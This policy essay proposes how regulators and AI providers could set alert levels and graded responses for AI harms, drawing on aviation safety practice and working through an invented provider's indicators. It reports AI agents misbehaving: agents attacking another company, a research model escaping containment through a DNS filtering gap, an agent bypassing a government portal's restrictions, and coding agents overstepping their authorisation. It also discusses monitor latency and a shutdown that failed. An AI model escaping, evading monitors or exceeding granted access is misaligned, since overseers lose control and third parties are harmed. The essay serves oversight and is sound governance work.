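None of these evaluators can order a company to adopt a number, and their access depends on agreements that the company chose to sign. The EU's code strengthens evaluators' position by requiring signatories to offer an adequate number of them free access, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. The access includes the model version with the fewest safeguards, and a company normally cannot block publication for more than 30 business days. This access covers only models, and an evaluator would also need the provider's usage records to find out how often a model harmed people in ordinary use.

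### Licensed private verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would turn outside evaluation into a licensed profession. It would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, and the arrangement would work as follows:

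1. An organisation that wants a licence proposes the tests, metrics and methods it would use to judge developers.
2. An official in the Department of Commerce grants the licence only if every part of the plan is adequate.
3. The developer hires a licensed verifier and gives it access to its records, systems and staff.
4. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the official and the developer at the same time, and recommends corrections.
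5. The official revokes the licence if models that the verifier approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

The last step is meant to discourage leniency. Developers choose and pay their verifiers, so a lenient verifier might attract more customers. The threat of losing its licence gives a verifier only a weak reason to be strict if the failures it overlooks are rare, because it could approve an inadequately protected model for years before anything went wrong.

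The bill requires "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" but sets no number for them. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. If the official read this as a comparison of averages, a model with $100 billion in expected benefits could be acceptable even with a 9% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. In aviation, by contrast, the limit of 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours doesn't depend on how profitable a route is.

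Different verifiers could also propose different metrics, which would make it hard to compare the developers they assess. The official could prevent this by setting minimum requirements for assessments, which the bill calls for. The bill, H.R. 9925, has five original cosponsors, including a Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its prospects are uncertain. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September.

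### How the candidates compare

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the powers and arrangements described above.

| Candidate | Legal authority | Access to data | Technical competence | Independence | Numbers set so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | Full control of their own models | Complete | High | Low | A few, including xAI's two abandoned limits |
| Frontier Model Forum | None | What members share | High | Low | No limit on harm |
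| EU AI Office | Strong, but lawyers dispute its reach | Can demand documents and model access | Good, but few staff | High | No limit on risk |
| US states | Strong, unless Congress intervenes | Incident reports; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Largely untested | High | Deadlines and fines only |
| White House accord | None | Depends on the auditors | Depends on the auditors | Unclear | None yet |
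| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None over providers | Mostly voluntary | High | Fairly high | No limit on harm |
| Insurers | By contract | What customers disclose | Limited by lack of past losses | Fairly high | Premiums, not safety limits |
| METR and other embedded evaluators | None | Deep, within an agreed scope | High | Partial | Estimates, not limits |
| Licensed verifiers, if Congress creates them | Through the regulator | Broad | Depends on licensing | Partial | None |

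The candidates with the best data tend to be the least independent, so either a provider or a regulator would have a serious weakness if it did the whole job alone. This is the main reason to divide the job.

### Dividing the work as aviation does

AI could use an arrangement similar to aviation's, which divides the work among ICAO, states and service providers:

| Task | In aviation | For AI |
|---|---|---|
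| Fix definitions and methods | ICAO | An international standards body, or a network of national AI institutes |
| Set objectives | The state | The EU's AI Office, or a national regulator |
| Propose indicators, targets and alert levels | The airline, airport or other provider | The AI provider |
| Accept or reject the proposal | The national regulator | The AI Office or national regulator, advised by independent evaluators |

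For a coding agent, the international body might define what counts as a harmful deletion and require providers to report how many occur per 100,000 tasks, along with the share their detectors miss. The regulator might set the objective that agents destroy less of their users' work each year. The provider would propose a target and an alert level, with the data and calculations behind them. The regulator could accept these or send them back with reasons.

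The provider does the part that needs detailed knowledge of the product, and someone without a financial interest in the answer checks it. The regulator doesn't need enough staff to design every indicator. Because all providers use the same method, the regulator can also see whether one company's proposed limit is much looser than another's.

The EU already has part of this arrangement. Signatories to the code write their own criteria and send them to an office that can demand changes. The office could start by publishing a common method for one or two indicators and asking signatories to use it. It could do this without an international agreement, but if only Europe used the method, companies would have another set of figures to produce.

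AI regulators should have the power to judge whether a provider's targets are acceptable, although ICAO no longer recommends that states do this. An airline with an easy target still has to meet many detailed rules on aircraft, crew and maintenance. AI providers have far fewer detailed rules to meet, so an easy target would leave more of the risk uncontrolled. The regulator should be able to reject a target for being too easy, and should publish its reasons when it accepts one.

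Many European states struggled to set aviation safety targets, so an AI regulator would do better to start with targets for a few well-measured events than with a number for a whole company's safety.

### Objections to this arrangement

AI has few leading providers, so a regulator has little to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) covers eight companies but lists safety frameworks for only five. Suppose five providers report 2, 3, 3, 4 and 12 harmful deletions per 100,000 tasks. The provider with 12 may have the most dangerous agent or may be the best at detecting deletions. The regulator cannot tell which from these figures alone, so it would have to investigate. But with only five providers, it could examine each one closely, which no aviation regulator can do for thousands of operators. Each large provider also has enough data to be compared with its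 own past record.

Commercial secrecy is a more practical obstacle. The number of tasks an agent carries out each month would interest competitors and investors, and removing a company's name does little to hide its identity when there are only a few companies. The provider can give such figures to the regulator in confidence and publish only the rates. The EU's code and the FRONTIER Act both separate what the public sees from what the regulator sees. Outsiders then can't recalculate a rate or choose a different denominator, so independent evaluators should check the confidential figures.

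Competition law could make providers wary of agreeing on numbers among themselves. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had illegally coordinated by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). An agreement to withdraw any model that crossed a shared alert level might attract a similar claim, because it would restrict what the companies sell.

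Companies probably take on much less antitrust risk by agreeing on how to count an event than by agreeing on when to stop selling a product. The risk should be smaller still if each company deals separately with a regulator that has the legal power to set limits. The US Chamber of Commerce found in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption for safety cooperation but welcomed guidance from regulators.

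The lack of common definitions would cause trouble from the start. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* points out that two companies could reach opposite verdicts on similar models because they measure dangerous abilities differently. Lawmakers also change their definitions quickly. In June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* draft counted any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures as a critical safety incident. In July, the FRONTIER Act dropped this category and added harm from a catastrophic risk that had materialised, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

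A user who tricked a chatbot into answering a forbidden question could have caused a critical incident under the June wording, but usually not under the July wording. The June definition might produce thousands of reports a year and the July definition almost none. No target or alert level would still work after such a change, so any shared limit first requires an agreed list of events.

The regulator might also come to see things as the industry does, a problem known as regulatory capture. It would need staff who understand the most advanced models, and most such people work for the companies or may want to later. Embedded evaluators may hesitate to criticise a company that can end their access. The FRONTIER Act has some protections against this. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding, and a developer could not tie payment for its separate yearly compliance audit to the result. Publishing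 each proposed limit next to the one the regulator accepted would also help, because outsiders could then question a regulator that had not asked for a stricter number in five years.

The risk of regulatory capture is a reason to design the arrangement carefully, but it isn't an argument for letting providers set the numbers. At worst, a captured regulator would accept what the provider proposed, which is roughly what happens now. However, the public might trust an official number more than it should.

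### What incident reports leave out

Incident-reporting laws will give regulators their first regular data on AI harms. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) describes a survey in which 76 experts rated 27 safety measures. Depending on the type of risk, 70% to 91% agreed that incident reporting and the sharing of security information were effective. For independent audits before release, the range was 62% to 87%. The survey collected opinions before most of the laws existed and did not measure what reporting achieved.

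The deadlines differ considerably:

| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
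| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours to the police if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Under the code, the reporting deadline is counted from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. The report has to cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the provider's response. A final report, due within 60 days after the incident is resolved, adds an analysis of the causes. These reports are useful for finding out why something went wrong and for warning other companies.

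Samwald and colleagues did not require reports to include exposure, which is the number of conversations or tasks the model handled in the same period as the incidents. If a provider reported four serious incidents in one year and eight in the next, the AI Office could not tell from the reports whether the incident rate had doubled or the provider's models had been used twice as much.

There may also be fewer reports than incidents, because a signatory that has several similar incidents within the reporting period can describe them all in one report.

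The code's limited coverage of near misses is a bigger gap, because there will probably be too few serious incidents to calculate an alert level from. Under the code, an incident report needs to include data on near misses only if they seem connected to the incident. A provider whose safeguards nearly failed 500 times without serious harm would have no incident to report. It might have to update its report on the model, but only if the near misses seriously weakened its case that the risk is acceptable.

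Regulators could fill much of this gap without new legislation. In the EU, signatories already have to describe how people use each model, and most must update the report on their most capable models every six months. The AI Office could ask them to add the number of conversations, agent tasks and hours of autonomous work for each model version, along with the number of near misses and the share of activity their detectors covered. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would let the regulator add items to incident reports by regulation. But providers should report exposure figures on a fixed schedule, not only after incidents, because a rate has to include the months without any.

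## What should happen when an alert level is breached

ICAO allows managers who evaluate a breach to decide that no remedy is needed, so a provider can count honestly, agree on a limit with its regulator, and still take no corrective action when its rate crosses that limit. An indicator can have several alert levels. According to ICAO, these often match levels of management and the urgency of action. For example, a rate above the +1 SD line might be reported to a safety manager within the month, and a rate above the +3 SD line to the chief executive the same day.

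ICAO wants decision makers to consider the context as well as the number, including known deficiencies in the data and the priorities of other people affected. This is sensible, but it gives a reluctant manager plenty of reasons to wait. Aviation has handled this problem well in one case and badly in another.

### Engine shutdowns on long routes

If a twin-engine airliner loses an engine over an ocean, it has to reach an airport on its remaining engine. US airlines therefore need special approval to fly these aircraft on routes that go more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport at single-engine speed, as the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) explains. An airline with this approval must track how often its engines shut down in flight.

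The limits are in a federal regulation, *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS*. They apply to a 12-month rolling average over all engines of the same type in the airline's approved fleet:

| Longest permitted flight to an airport on one engine | Limit per 1,000 engine hours | Equivalent to one shutdown in | Chance that the second engine also fails on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
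| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| Up to 180 minutes (207 in the North Pacific) | 0.03 | 33,000 hours | 1 in 11,000 for 180 minutes |
| Longer | 0.02 | 50,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 for five hours |

The last column is a simple calculation that assumes engines fail independently and exactly at the limit. The limits tighten about as fast as the flight to safety lengthens, so the chance of losing the second engine stays roughly the same.

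An airline that exceeds its limit must comprehensively review its operations for common causes and systemic errors. Within 30 days, it must send the FAA a report of its investigation and any necessary corrective action. Common causes matter because the calculation above is invalid if one mistake can stop both engines. For the same reason, the regulation restricts maintenance on two matching critical systems during one visit. If the airline can't avoid this, a different technician must work on each system, or a second qualified person must directly supervise the work.

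The FAA can act before the rate rises, because an airline must report each unplanned shutdown within 96 hours, along with other events such as losing fuel or turning back because of a fault. The airline must then investigate the cause and take corrective action that the FAA accepts. When the rate crosses the limit, the FAA should already know about every shutdown that contributed to it.

The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2008) has the same three limits and the same 30-day deadline. A bad year therefore cannot loosen an airline's limits, whereas it could if the airline recalculated its alert level from its own recent record.

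Fixed limits produce false alarms in small fleets. An airline with three twin-engine aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, accumulates 24,000 engine hours a year. One shutdown gives it a rate of 0.042 per 1,000 engine hours, which exceeds the two stricter limits. Even if its true rate were only 0.01, it would have a 21% chance of at least one shutdown in a year. An airline with 20 of these aircraft and the same true rate would have an 8% chance of exceeding the strictest limit.

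These false alarms are tolerable because the regulation requires only a review and a report, and doesn't automatically stop the flights. An AI provider could accept a similar rule for most of its indicators without worrying that one unlucky month would force its product off the market.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, and Boeing began work on a software fix.

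In December, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software, according to the US House transportation committee's 2020 final report on its investigation. The aircraft kept flying. A second one crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later.

Fifteen crashes over several decades is about one every two or three years. At that average rate, the chance of a crash in any four months would be between 10% and 15%. The chance should have been lower at first, because Boeing had delivered only a small part of the eventual fleet. So FAA officials could believe they had time for the software fix, as long as pilots followed the new instructions in the meantime.

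No rule required a specific action in response to the estimate. Officials had to decide whether the interim measure was good enough and for how long, knowing that grounding the aircraft would be very expensive for airlines and Boeing. They grounded it only after a second crash.

Continuing to operate above a safety limit is sometimes acceptable. When the Pacific's airspace missed its collision-risk target, states kept it open and worked on the causes. But a named senior person should make and sign the decision to continue. The decision should list the interim measures and the evidence that they work, and it should expire after a few weeks unless that person renews it.

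### What has set off action in AI

In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold for cyber capability. The company sets this threshold below the level of ability it considers critical, so reaching it is an early warning. As planned, the company evaluated the model more often and sped up its work on safeguards, and the model stayed on the market. The threshold was based on scores in tests of hacking ability, not on how often people had used the model for hacking.

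Anthropic relied on judgement when it declared in November 2026 that its research-acceleration threshold had been met, since it was acting on an expectation. Its stock market listing went ahead nine days later, according to the Associated Press, and no pause comparable to OpenAI's has become public. Investors and regulators learned something useful from the declaration, but outsiders have little evidence of what changed inside the company as a result.

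Acting on an expectation gives a company more time to prepare, which is valuable when progress is fast. But it also makes the end of the alert hard to define, because an expectation, unlike a rate, can't be measured against a limit. When a company declares a breach on this basis, it should state what it will do and what evidence would change its mind.

Fortune reported in its article on Waymo's crash record that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 after only a few events. Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted, and then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars continued to run on city streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week.

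California had good reason to act despite Waymo's low rate of injury crashes. A car that drives into a closed section of road could kill a whole crew of workers, and an injury rate measured over 270 million miles would not reflect that risk until such a crash occurred. The state also limited its action to the roads where the problem arose.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has stopped work several times and changed its rules as it did so. In July 2026, its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's immediate response was to pause frontier models in any job on its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs individually and restarted those that were safe under new controls. In August, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement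 learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical hacking ability.

The August post also set out a rule for serious alerts. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas in the 737 MAX case it was in practice on those who wanted to stop.

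A month later, the system failed in a real emergency. On 20 September, a research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took about two and a half more hours to end the run by hand.

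OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. OpenAI later said the pause began on 20 September, but it became public on about 25 September, just after the company disclosed other incidents involving US government websites. The company said it would resume the work "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It also expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

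That condition leaves the decision entirely to OpenAI. TechSpot reports more specific conditions, which required the company to validate its fixes and complete further adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to break the safeguards. OpenAI would not resume training the model that escaped, and planned a new run with improved alignment. Work restarted on 1 October, after 11 days.

OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system itself goes down. This is a clear improvement on two and a half hours, but it excludes the time taken to reach the decision. Under the August rule, the alert could take 30 minutes to arrive and the teams could take another 30 to assess it, so a model might still run for about an hour before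 it is stopped.

If a research model reaches the internet, the most obvious kind of escape, OpenAI's system now automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work without waiting for a human decision, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, which summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Models and their safeguards must also pass a safety review before they move from research to employee use, and another before public release.

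The aviation and AI cases compare as follows:

| Case | What set off the action | Kind of trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine shutdowns | Rate above a fixed limit | Number | Review, and report within 30 days |
| 737 MAX | Second crash, three months after the FAA's estimate | Event | Grounding |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Test results at an alert threshold | Number | More evaluation, faster work on safeguards |
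| OpenAI, July and August | Attack on Hugging Face; early evidence on Astra | Event and judgement | Paused jobs and some training |
| OpenAI, September | Model reached the internet | Event | 11-day pause |
| Anthropic | Expected acceleration of research | Judgement | Public declaration |
| Waymo | Cars entered a closure and one tried to pass police | Event | Barred from freeways |

A rate of harm in ordinary use did not trigger the action in any of the AI cases. A response plan therefore has to cover single serious events as well as rates, as the engine regulation does.

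### A graded response

An AI provider could respond to a breach in five steps. The 30-day limit for an investigation comes from the engine regulation, and the other time limits below are suggestions. The limits would need adjusting to suit the product and any legal reporting deadlines.

| Step | Who decides | Time limit | Who must know | What permits a return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the data | Monitoring team and a separate audit team | One working day | Head of safety | Both teams agree in writing that the alert was an error |
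| 2. Investigate | Head of safety | 30 days | Senior managers; the regulator, if it accepted the alert level | The provider has fixed the cause, or further data point to chance |
| 3. Tighten safeguards | Head of safety, without the product team's consent | Three days after confirming a problem | Senior managers, regulator, affected customers | The rate stays below the alert level for an agreed amount of use |
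| 4. Restrict a function | A senior executive outside the product team; on-call staff in an emergency | One day, or minutes in an emergency | Users of the function, regulator, board | People who did not build the fix have tested it, and a limited trial succeeds |
| 5. Withdraw the model | Chief executive or board; the regulator, where the law allows; on-call staff in an emergency | Same day | Public, regulator, other providers | A written safety case, outside review and the board's approval |

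The teams should check the data first, because a new detector or definition can change the measured rate more than any change in safety. This check needs a short deadline because it is also the easiest way to delay a response. If the teams can't explain the alert as an error within a day, they should treat it as real.

The investigation should look for a common cause, as an airline must after too many engine shutdowns. Thirty harmful deletions by a coding agent might be unrelated mistakes, or they might all come from one faulty software update that the provider could quickly reverse. Investigators should also be free to conclude that the rise was due to chance, as long as they record why. Without that option, they will feel obliged to name a cause even when they haven't found one.

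Tighter safeguards often cause problems of their own. For example, users may tire of an agent's requests for confirmation and approve them all. The provider should watch for such problems and decide how long to keep a temporary safeguard.

The provider can restrict one function and keep the rest of the service running. It might switch off an agent's access to email, or prevent the agent from running unattended overnight. It can also return users to the previous version of the model, an option aviation seldom has. The previous version must still be available, though, and it may have faults the new one was meant to fix.

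A provider should withdraw a model when the problem affects so much of its behaviour that no restriction would contain it, or when the provider doesn't understand a failure that could cause great harm. Withdrawing a model is much easier before its public release, as OpenAI showed when it abandoned the training run of the model that had escaped.

A provider shouldn't have to go through the steps in order. If an agent breaks into another company's computers, the provider should restrict it immediately and investigate afterwards. If an error rate rises modestly, the provider should start at the first step and will usually stop at the second.

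Each deadline also needs a default action, because otherwise the easiest option is always to ask for more analysis. If the investigation isn't finished after 30 days, the provider should tighten its safeguards anyway. If the tighter safeguards don't bring the rate down by an agreed date, it should restrict the function. Managers could still overrule the default, but they would have to sign a decision to continue and tell the regulator.

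### Who decides, and who finds out

The person who decides how to respond to a breach must be able to act against the interests of the product team. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. This process is reasonable for deciding whether to release a model next month, but it would be far too slow for stopping an escaped agent. The people on duty therefore need authority to stop a model without asking anyone, and senior managers can decide later whether to restart it.

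Those affected outside the company also need to know quickly. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, but the authorities learned of it only in September, according to TechSpot. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records, but the portal's operators went about three months without a chance to check this for themselves or fix the weakness. An organisation whose systems an agent has entered should be told within a day or two, before the provider has finished its investigation.

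### When to return to normal

One good month after a breach is weak evidence that a fix has worked, because the rate may have fallen by chance. The provider should decide in advance how much use to observe and what result would be good enough.

Suppose the coding agent's rate has doubled from 12 to 24 harmful deletions per 100,000 tasks. The provider switches off the function responsible, tries to fix it, and restores it for a trial of 100,000 tasks. If the trial produces no more than 15 deletions, the provider will restore the function for everyone. The agent has an 84% chance of passing if the fix has brought the rate back to 12, and only about a 3% chance if the fix has done nothing.

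This doesn't work for rare events, because a model that has escaped once in a year would probably go a month without escaping even if nobody had fixed anything. The provider then has to rely on tests of the safeguards and a written argument that the original escape route and similar ones are closed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, goes further and argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, whether or not there has been an incident. OpenAI treats full safety cases, like those used in other safety-critical industries, as an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

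A function should also return in stages. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI restarted its research jobs one by one and prioritized moving safety and alignment work to the more secure environments. This let it resume the most useful work before everything was ready.

### Automatic or discretionary action

Automatic action is quick, and nobody can talk the system out of it. Discretion allows people to recognise a false alarm or to notice that stopping would do more harm than carrying on. Which is better depends mainly on how much a mistaken stop would cost:

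Stop if: chance that the alert is genuine × harm that stopping would prevent > cost of stopping

Suppose one in 1,000 research jobs tries to leave its sandbox. The monitor catches 90% of these attempts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other jobs, so about 15% of its alerts are genuine. If pausing a job costs $20,000 and an escape would cause $5 million of damage, pausing is worthwhile whenever an alert has more than a 0.4% chance of being genuine. The system should therefore pause a flagged job at once, even though most alerts are false.

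Now suppose an alert is just as likely to be genuine but concerns a public model, and withdrawing the model for a day would cost its users $3 million. If withdrawal could prevent $5 million of damage, it would be justified only if the chance that the alert is genuine exceeded 60%, so someone should investigate before withdrawing the model. If the possible damage were $1 billion, the required chance would fall to 0.3%, and the model should be withdrawn before the investigation.

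These numbers are invented, and a provider will seldom know the real ones precisely, but they support automatically pausing research jobs and separate functions that users can do without for an hour. When ordinary errors breach a calculated alert level, the only automatic responses should be to notify people and start the time limit for an investigation. A provider with many indicators will get several false alarms a year, and it can't withdraw its product each time.

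Stopping a system can harm people who depend on it. A hospital that has organised its night shift around an AI tool may not have enough staff to work without it. Someone in distress who talks to a chatbot every evening may find it gone without explanation. Stopping can also push people towards something more dangerous. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on city streets, taking them off those streets would probably cause more injuries than it prevented, at least until Waymo had fixed the problem. The figure of 82% fewer injury crashes isn't specific to freeways, so it doesn't show whether the same is true there.

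A provider can reduce this disruption by keeping an earlier version of the model ready and by telling important customers in advance to plan for an interruption. A day's notice would help most users, but the provider can't give it if an agent is attacking someone's systems.

Monitoring uses computing power even when there is no alert. OpenAI estimated in August that it added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Automatic systems also need regular testing. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed on 20 September. A provider should trigger its own shutdown on a harmless job every few weeks, without warning the staff on duty, and record how long each stage takes. A system that stops everything when it breaks down, as Control Room does, suits research, but in a service that people rely on, it would turn every technical fault into an outage.

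### Penalties and honest reporting

A heavy penalty for every breach would discourage providers from detecting them. Staff might classify an incident as minor or put off improving a detector, and managers might propose a looser alert level. Because the provider holds nearly all the data, the regulator could easily mistake the lack of reported breaches for an improvement in safety.

In September, OpenAI disclosed six incidents and began a new process for staff to report safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Under its current rules, employees can propose that the company make an incident public, and the Safety Advisory Group handles any disagreement. In November, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped their testing environments, according to EconoTimes. The state may have good grounds, and it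 is asking the court to order better safeguards, but the lawsuit may also lead other companies' lawyers to advise them to disclose less.

The regulator should penalize conduct that the provider fully controls: hiding a breach, reporting it late, missing the deadline for an investigation, or lifting a restriction without meeting the agreed conditions. The first breach of an alert level should lead only to the steps in the plan. If the provider keeps breaching it, the regulator should require a stronger step, such as restricting the function, before it considers a fine. Excusing every reported breach would let a provider exceed the same limit every quarter as long as it filed the paperwork.

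Individual employees need protection as well. The engineer who notices that an agent has copied a password may also be the one who gave the agent access. If engineers could lose a bonus or a job for reporting such mistakes, the provider will learn about them later and from someone else. ICAO's manual devotes a chapter to protecting safety data and the people who supply it, with some exceptions. An AI provider could promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake that they report promptly, but exclude deliberate or reckless conduct.

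## A worked example with one AI provider and three indicators

Tarnbrook, the Authority and all their figures below are invented. Tarnbrook sells a chatbot and an AI agent for office work and programming. The Authority is a regulator that can accept or reject a provider's safety figures. The two agree on three indicators: agent actions outside authorised limits, severe harm, and the share of agent deployments that Tarnbrook monitors. They don't combine these into an overall level, and ICAO no longer requires states to do so.

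### Defining actions outside authorised limits

Last year Tarnbrook confirmed 240 actions outside authorised limits in 40 million monitored tasks. That is 6 per million tasks, or 20 a month. Real figures suggest this scale is plausible. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. If there were at least 20 million runs, the rate was no more than about 50 per million. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests.

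The definition takes the two sides longer to agree on than the numbers. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) sorts 199 incidents involving AI agents by cause, and Tarnbrook borrows three of its categories:

- The agent left the scope of its task (27 incidents).
- It acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong folder or recipient (25).
- It took a high-impact action for which a human process would require a confirmation or a limit (27).

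The last category is awkward because the agent may technically have had permission. In some of these incidents, coding agents used employees' accounts to push internal screenshots to public repositories. Tarnbrook and the Authority decide to count such an action if one of Tarnbrook's written rules required confirmation. Tarnbrook could then lower its count by deleting the rule, so it has to tell the Authority before changing any such rule.

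Users also often don't say what the agent may touch. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) found that the coding agent Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do. Without that statement, it overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios. Tarnbrook therefore counts an event whether or not the user stated the limit. Two reviewers separately judge what the user's request allowed, and a third settles disagreements. Tarnbrook's tests also have to use requests as vague as its customers' real ones.

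### The target and alert levels for agent actions

Tarnbrook proposes a target 5% below the baseline, and the Authority asks for 10%. The Authority argues that an agent that had not improved would meet the 5% target by luck in about 23% of years, but the 10% target in only about 6%. They settle on the 10% target, which is 5.4 events per million tasks, or 216 in 40 million.

Tarnbrook could also miss the target through bad luck. If its agent improved by exactly 10%, Tarnbrook would still miss the target in about half of all years. If the agent improved by 20%, Tarnbrook would miss it in only about 4% of years. Tarnbrook's engineers should therefore aim for 20%, and the Authority should respond to a narrow miss by asking questions.

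Chance affects an indicator more when it counts few events. ICAO's *High- and lower-consequence indicators and target and alert levels* (2017), a workshop exercise, sets a target of 10% improvement for a state that averaged 4.2 accidents a year. Even if safety did not improve, the state would meet that target by chance in about 40% of years.

For the alert levels, Tarnbrook uses the standard deviation method with the Poisson SD, which is the square root of the expected count:

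20 + √20 = 24.5

20 + 2√20 = 28.9

20 + 3√20 = 33.4

Under ICAO's three rules, a breach is at least 34 events in one month, 29 in each of two consecutive months, or 25 in each of three consecutive months. If nothing changed, the rules would produce a false alarm about once in 13 years.

The population SD that ICAO uses would have put the top line at 30.9, because Tarnbrook's monthly counts last year ranged from 14 to 27, with an SD of only 3.6. That line alone would raise a false alarm about every six years, compared with every 31 years for the line at 33.4. The alert level would have been too strict because the counts happened to vary little that year.

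The Poisson SD is also less reliable when counts are small. University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of lecture slides, gives the common guideline that limits based on it are reasonable when the expected count is at least 10. If Tarnbrook split its 20 monthly events evenly among four customer groups, each group's expected count would be five, and Tarnbrook should switch to exact Poisson probabilities. With the simple formula, at least one group would cross its 3 SD line by chance about once every four years.

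The lines also have to follow usage. If the number of tasks doubles, the 3 SD line tightens from 10.0 to 8.8 events per million tasks:

| Tasks per month | Expected events | 3 SD line, in events | 3 SD line, per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.33 million | 20 | 33.4 | 10.0 |
| 6.67 million | 40 | 59.0 | 8.8 |

The agreement therefore makes Tarnbrook recalculate the lines every month from the actual number of tasks.

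### Severe harm

The second indicator counts deaths, injuries that need hospital treatment, and losses above $10 million to which Tarnbrook's chatbot materially contributed. Tarnbrook knows of none in last year's 300 million conversations. By the rule of three, the lowest upper bound this record supports is 1 case in 100 million conversations. At Tarnbrook's volume, that rate would mean three cases a year, so a year with no known cases does not rule out substantial harm.

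The two sides set no target rate, because Tarnbrook could not show that it had met a target much stricter than this. The alert level is a single confirmed case.

ICAO suggests combining data across an industry or region when severe outcomes are rare. If four similar providers also each had 300 million conversations and no cases, the five together would have 1.5 billion conversations with no cases. The upper bound on their combined rate would be 1 in 500 million. One case at any of the five would raise that bound to about 1 in 320 million.

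The stricter bound applies to Tarnbrook only if the five chatbots are about equally dangerous. The pooled record is compatible with three cases a year across all five providers, and all three could be Tarnbrook's. Its rate would then be 1 in 100 million, the same as its bound before pooling. The calculation also assumes that the providers define severe harm in the same way, that cases occur independently, and, least plausibly, that each provider hears about every case.

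### Monitoring coverage

The third indicator, a leading one, is the share of agent deployments that Tarnbrook monitors. Tarnbrook has 250 deployments, each with its own tools and permissions, and monitors 228 of them, or 91%. The target is 98% by December, which means at least 245.

This indicator has a target but no statistical alert level. ICAO does the same in its runway example, where an aerodrome aims for at least 98% compliance with the rules for reporting runway surface conditions. The Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority also gives no formula for some indicators, such as audit findings and voluntary hazard reports, and writes only "Consideration" where the alert level would go.

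An alert line based on the standard deviation would not help here because coverage falls when somebody launches a deployment without connecting the monitor, not by chance. Tarnbrook can find out who did it. Each month the company gives the Authority a list of the unmonitored deployments, with a reason and an end date for each.

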